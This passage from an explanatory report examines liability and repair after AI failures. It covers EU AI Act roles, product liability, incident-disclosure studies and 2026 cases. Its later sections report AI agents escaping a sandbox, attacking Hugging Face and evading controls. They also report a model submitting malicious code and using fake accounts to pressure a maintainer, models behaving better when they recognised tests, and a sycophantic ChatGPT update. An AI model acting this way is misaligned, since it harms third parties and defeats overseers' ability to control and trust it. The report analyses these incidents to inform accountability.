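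Reed and colleagues propose a compromise in which regulated businesses, such as banks, would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also recognise what developers and other suppliers contribute, know and can prevent. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research, but the funding is not an obvious source of bias because the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

Which party is best placed to act depends on the fault. The shop should set its refund limit, because it knows its own prices and can act the same day. If thousands of deployers face the same weakness in a hosted model, the developer can fix it once for all of them, while asking each deployer to work around it would repeat the trouble with Log4j. Sometimes the user is best placed, as when a customer lies to get a refund and knows more about the lie than either company does.

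### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives each role its own duties but names the roles differently. It calls the developer the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Whoever builds a system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name is that system's provider. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work, so a shop that builds and uses its own agent is both a system provider and a deployer.

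| Role in the Act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
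| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on the label "high-risk", which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary customer-service agent must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but it is not high-risk, so the heavier duties do not apply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk, and argue that the Act assumes clearer divisions between roles than agents allow.

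Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk. It must also tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer therefore has to act before anyone has established the cause, which is a sensible way around the problem of many hands.

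#### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. The shop would become such a provider if it began using its agent to decide which customers could pay in instalments, because judging creditworthiness is a high-risk use.

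The original provider then stops being responsible as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. They also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. These rules address the knowledge gap that Reed and colleagues describe.

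The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy might be enough, and the deployer would then lose the provider's help just as it takes on the heavier duties. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access the system's provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt from that rule, but general-purpose models are not.

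Article 25 is among the rules for high-risk systems that were due to start applying in August 2026 but have been delayed. The EU's governments gave final approval to the delay in June, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was also still writing guidelines on responsibility along the chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

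Delay also reduces the number of systems the rules will ever cover, because a high-risk system already in use on the starting date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

#### Changing the model itself

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act does not settle who must comply when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A shop that fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it a little further on its own data, would use far less than that.

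The test is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing for safety, because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues similarly object to rules based on computing power, which they consider a poor guide to the harms that different uses may cause.

Supervision also depends on who made the model. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both and can order corrections or withdraw the system from the market. If the shop builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. After a failure, the two regulators would have to work out which part was at fault before either could be sure which company to order to fix it.

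### Who pays for injuries

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, governs who compensates a victim. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

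If the shop's agent told a customer that it was safe to cover a heater and the house burned down, the customer could try to claim from the shop, and might also claim from the developer as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, their liability is joint and several. Neither can use a contract to reduce what it owes the customer, although their contract may decide which of them finally bears the cost. The Directive therefore allows victims to be paid before the companies settle their shares, as Boeing did voluntarily for the Ethiopian families.

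Two limits of the Directive matter for an agent that mostly talks. It does not treat mere information as a product, so the shop might argue that a wrong answer is not a software defect. It covers injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer whom the agent misled about a refund would need a different legal claim.

In the United States, liability for AI depends mostly on state law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out one form of blaming the computer, an excuse that Nissenbaum described. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was at fault. The developer and the shop may therefore still blame each other, and a court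 would have to divide the fault.

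## What has followed AI incidents so far

Courts have divided fault for an AI failure among several parties in very few cases. Two studies of incident databases provide more evidence, as do several failures since 2024 that led a company or government to act.

### What the incident records show

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its founders modelled it on aviation databases, but it has no investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025 to see how developers, deployers and others responded.

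Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged official responses, meaning public statements by an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI. Of the 163 reports they had tagged, covering 48 incidents, only five fitted that definition. The rest recorded the reactions of victims and lawmakers, or companies' answers to journalists or regulators. In those answers, companies often blamed somebody else. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the tool themselves. None of the five official statements explained what the company would do differently.

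The study supports the claim that having an identifiable company responsible is not enough to ensure a response. A single company was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is weak evidence that having a single company responsible makes a response less likely, because the gap is only about six incidents (16 rather than the expected 22) and the tags mix companies' statements with other people's reactions.

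Richards and colleagues also found that large technology companies responded to failures in chatbots they ran themselves, but found no responses from them to similar failures when other businesses had deployed their language models. There were tentative signs that companies responded more fully when a regulator had power over the harm or when the victim was an organisation. The database over-represents surprising events and English-language news, and a company may repair a fault without saying so.

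Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined whether AI harms appear in companies' disclosures to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk and checked samples against a human coder's classifications. They could compare the company's filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

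In half of these incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

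The share of incidents involving a risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the share for harms to society hardly changed. Even where disclosure improved, it may do little for safety. The law that reduced injuries in US mines made owners report actual violations, whereas these filings mostly contain general warnings. Companies that had already disclosed the relevant risk before an incident added nothing about it afterwards in 88% of cases.

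The study leaves out companies that were not registered, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also counted a warning as a match if it covered the same type of risk as the incident, so the true share of incidents that companies had properly warned about is probably lower. The study measured disclosure rather than repair, but it mentions some repairs, such as Cruise's recall of the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and attributes them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

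### The US government withdraws two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from accessing the models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

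This was similar to grounding an aircraft, but it relied on export rules, which are an odd legal basis for it. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the same models with the same weakness. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export rules are poorly suited to this purpose.

Amazon had reported a technique that got Fable 5 to help with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a separate program that screens for this behaviour and blocks it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the service now passes blocked requests to an older model and tells the user. Anthropic also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s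 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 27 June, MeriTalk reported, and lifted the controls three days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Every customer got the new safeguard at once.

The repair was narrower than that speed suggests. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique. A classifier can block a behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. The government also published nothing like the FAA's list of seven safety issues for the MAX. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders could not test whether the model met that condition.

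Critics also doubted the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the process arbitrary and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of Claude. Even if so, the order led to a specific safeguard within three weeks. But a company that thinks an order is political has less reason to expect that fixing the fault will get the order lifted.

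An executive order the same month asked for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it, a secrecy De Mooy (2026) criticised in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Outsiders cannot see what the framework requires, so it is hard to score as a change of duty.

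### OpenAI stops its own training

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

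OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. Later that month it paused training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that under new controls announced in August, monitoring software would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would pause the run if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent without permission to use the internet found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further by attacking it.

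The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes stronger controls. The most advanced training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds do not include the time the company takes to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

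Like AWS and CrowdStrike, OpenAI acted quickly without an order from a regulator. The September escape shows the drawback of this, because the company had itself judged its August controls adequate. OpenAI has also taken on new duties, including an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Most of these duties are self-imposed. Fortune (2026) noted that the company's published pledge to halt development if a model reaches a critical level of risk was voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a policy.

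Outside checks remain limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can still find things a company has not reported. In September, the research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of the second escape. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this.

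### Two reports on one test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The Institute says no harm resulted.

At least two organisations shared responsibility. Anthropic had trained the model, while the test ran with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The maintainer had no part in the test but could refuse the code.

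In October the Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Each had contributed to the event it was examining, so neither was as independent as the NTSB is when it investigates a plane crash. But having two accounts makes it harder for either party to put all the blame on the other, and Anthropic did not rely on the test conditions to excuse the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty".

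The Institute also reran the scenario, which accident investigators can rarely do with a crash. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This suggests that a developer cannot confirm a repair by asking the model whether an action is right.

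Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that the models themselves improved. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. The replays alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and young people

The companion service Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families, so no jury divided the fault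 between the two companies.

The companies changed their products long before any verdict.

| Claim | Product change that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: the Florida suit against Character.AI | The company announced more protections for minors the same week |
| December 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | It announced a separate model for teenagers within days |
| August 2025: the parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI over his death | OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September |
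| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | In October it announced a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, to take effect by 25 November |
| October 2026: eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI, alleging that it wrongly presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children | OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October |

The date of the parental controls comes from a copy of OpenAI's announcements on Longterm Wiki, and the date of the 2026 protections comes from OpenAI's *Safety* page. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes the eight states' complaints.

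The timing fits lawsuits prompting repair, but it may exaggerate their effect. Character.AI must have started building its new model for teenagers before the Texas suit, because a company can't build one in a few days. The suit may have influenced only the date of the announcement. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The strongest change, the ban for under-18s, came a year after the first suit, when families, regulators and the press were all putting pressure on the company.

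Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the alleged cyberattacks and the company's public statements about safety. The suit did not cause OpenAI's second pause, which had ended six weeks earlier, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued.

Lawsuits may also leave victims with little compensation if the defendant is bankrupt, as in the Vitek implant cases. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. Anyone who now wins damages against the old company may recover little, so a wealthier defendant such as Google matters more.

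### Which mechanisms carry over

All the corrected services above ran on computers that their companies controlled. Companies also release models in other ways, and the earlier cases suggest three questions to ask about each.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Agent in a deployer's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone apply the fix centrally? | Yes, the developer | No, it can only publish a better version | Partly: the developer can change a hosted model, but each deployer must change its own instructions and tools |
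| Can anyone find the copies? | Yes | Only copies on public sites and known services | The developer knows its customers but may not know what each has built |
| Who can verify the change? | The developer; outsiders can test answers but usually can't inspect the model | Anyone can test the published version, but not private or altered copies | Mainly the deployer, in its own setting |

Stop-use orders carry over best to hosted models, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Developers can also return to an earlier version without an order. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to withdraw it three days later. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers in a survey whether they had tested their ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. It is reasonable to require this test of every company that hosts a model,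 because AWS and CrowdStrike both struggled to recover from failures their own systems had caused.

Central control meant that businesses relying on Fable 5 lost it without notice because of a weakness they had not caused. As with the Philips machines, an abrupt ban could be harmful if hospitals or other essential services had no substitute.

An open-weight model is more like Log4j. A regulator could order the sites that host its files to remove them and cloud companies to stop running it, but private copies would remain. A deadline such as CISA's could make government agencies replace the model, and the European approach to software components could make anyone who sells a product containing it responsible for its faults. These measures would work slowly. Open-weight models have one advantage over hosted ones: a downloaded copy doesn't change unless somebody changes it, so a researcher can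 repeat a test on the same model a year later.

Duties are hardest to assign when an agent is built into a deployer's product. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This is a sensible minimum that resembles the division of work in cloud contracts. But it doesn't cover faults that arise from how those systems combine, as with the shop's refund agent, where the model trusted a customer's lie and the shop set no limit. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers can change an AI system without notifying deployers, so a safe combination may become unsafe without the deployer knowing.

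The Takata airbag recalls are probably the best precedent. Each carmaker had to repair its own cars, whatever the supplier did. Under a similar arrangement for AI, each deployer would have to test the finished agent and be able to switch it off. Developers would have to tell deployers about known weaknesses and warn them before changing a model.

### Why a repair is hard to prove

Boeing's engineers could point to the part of MCAS that relied on one sensor, rewrite it and explain why the new version would ignore a false reading. A language model has no such part to rewrite, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted. Nobody wrote an instruction to deceive a maintainer or believe a false refund claim. Developers can retrain the model, give it new instructions or put filters around it, but they often can't say exactly what was wrong inside it.

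They therefore rely mainly on tests, which cannot easily establish very low failure rates. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 30,000 clean trials support a rate below one in 10,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles 10 million requests. Showing a rate below one in 10 million would take 30 million clean trials. Aircraft makers justify such low rates partly by calculating how separate components fail, and nobody yet has a comparable method for the internal workings of a language model.

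The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that had been through the company's tests but failed in new ways when staff used it. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. That was a good response, but the tests improved only after the model had done something nobody had thought to test for. And if a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, more trials of the same kind will not help.

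A model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task, may help investigators find out why it acted as it did. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the risk that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

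In September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

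For now, repairs to the software around a model are easier to verify than repairs to the model itself. An outside inspector could confirm that a training system has no internet connection, or that a shop's agent can't pay more than $100. Several of the 2026 repairs were of this kind, including OpenAI's new containment and the classifier for Fable 5. These repairs leave the model's tendencies largely unchanged, so they protect people only while the software stays in place.
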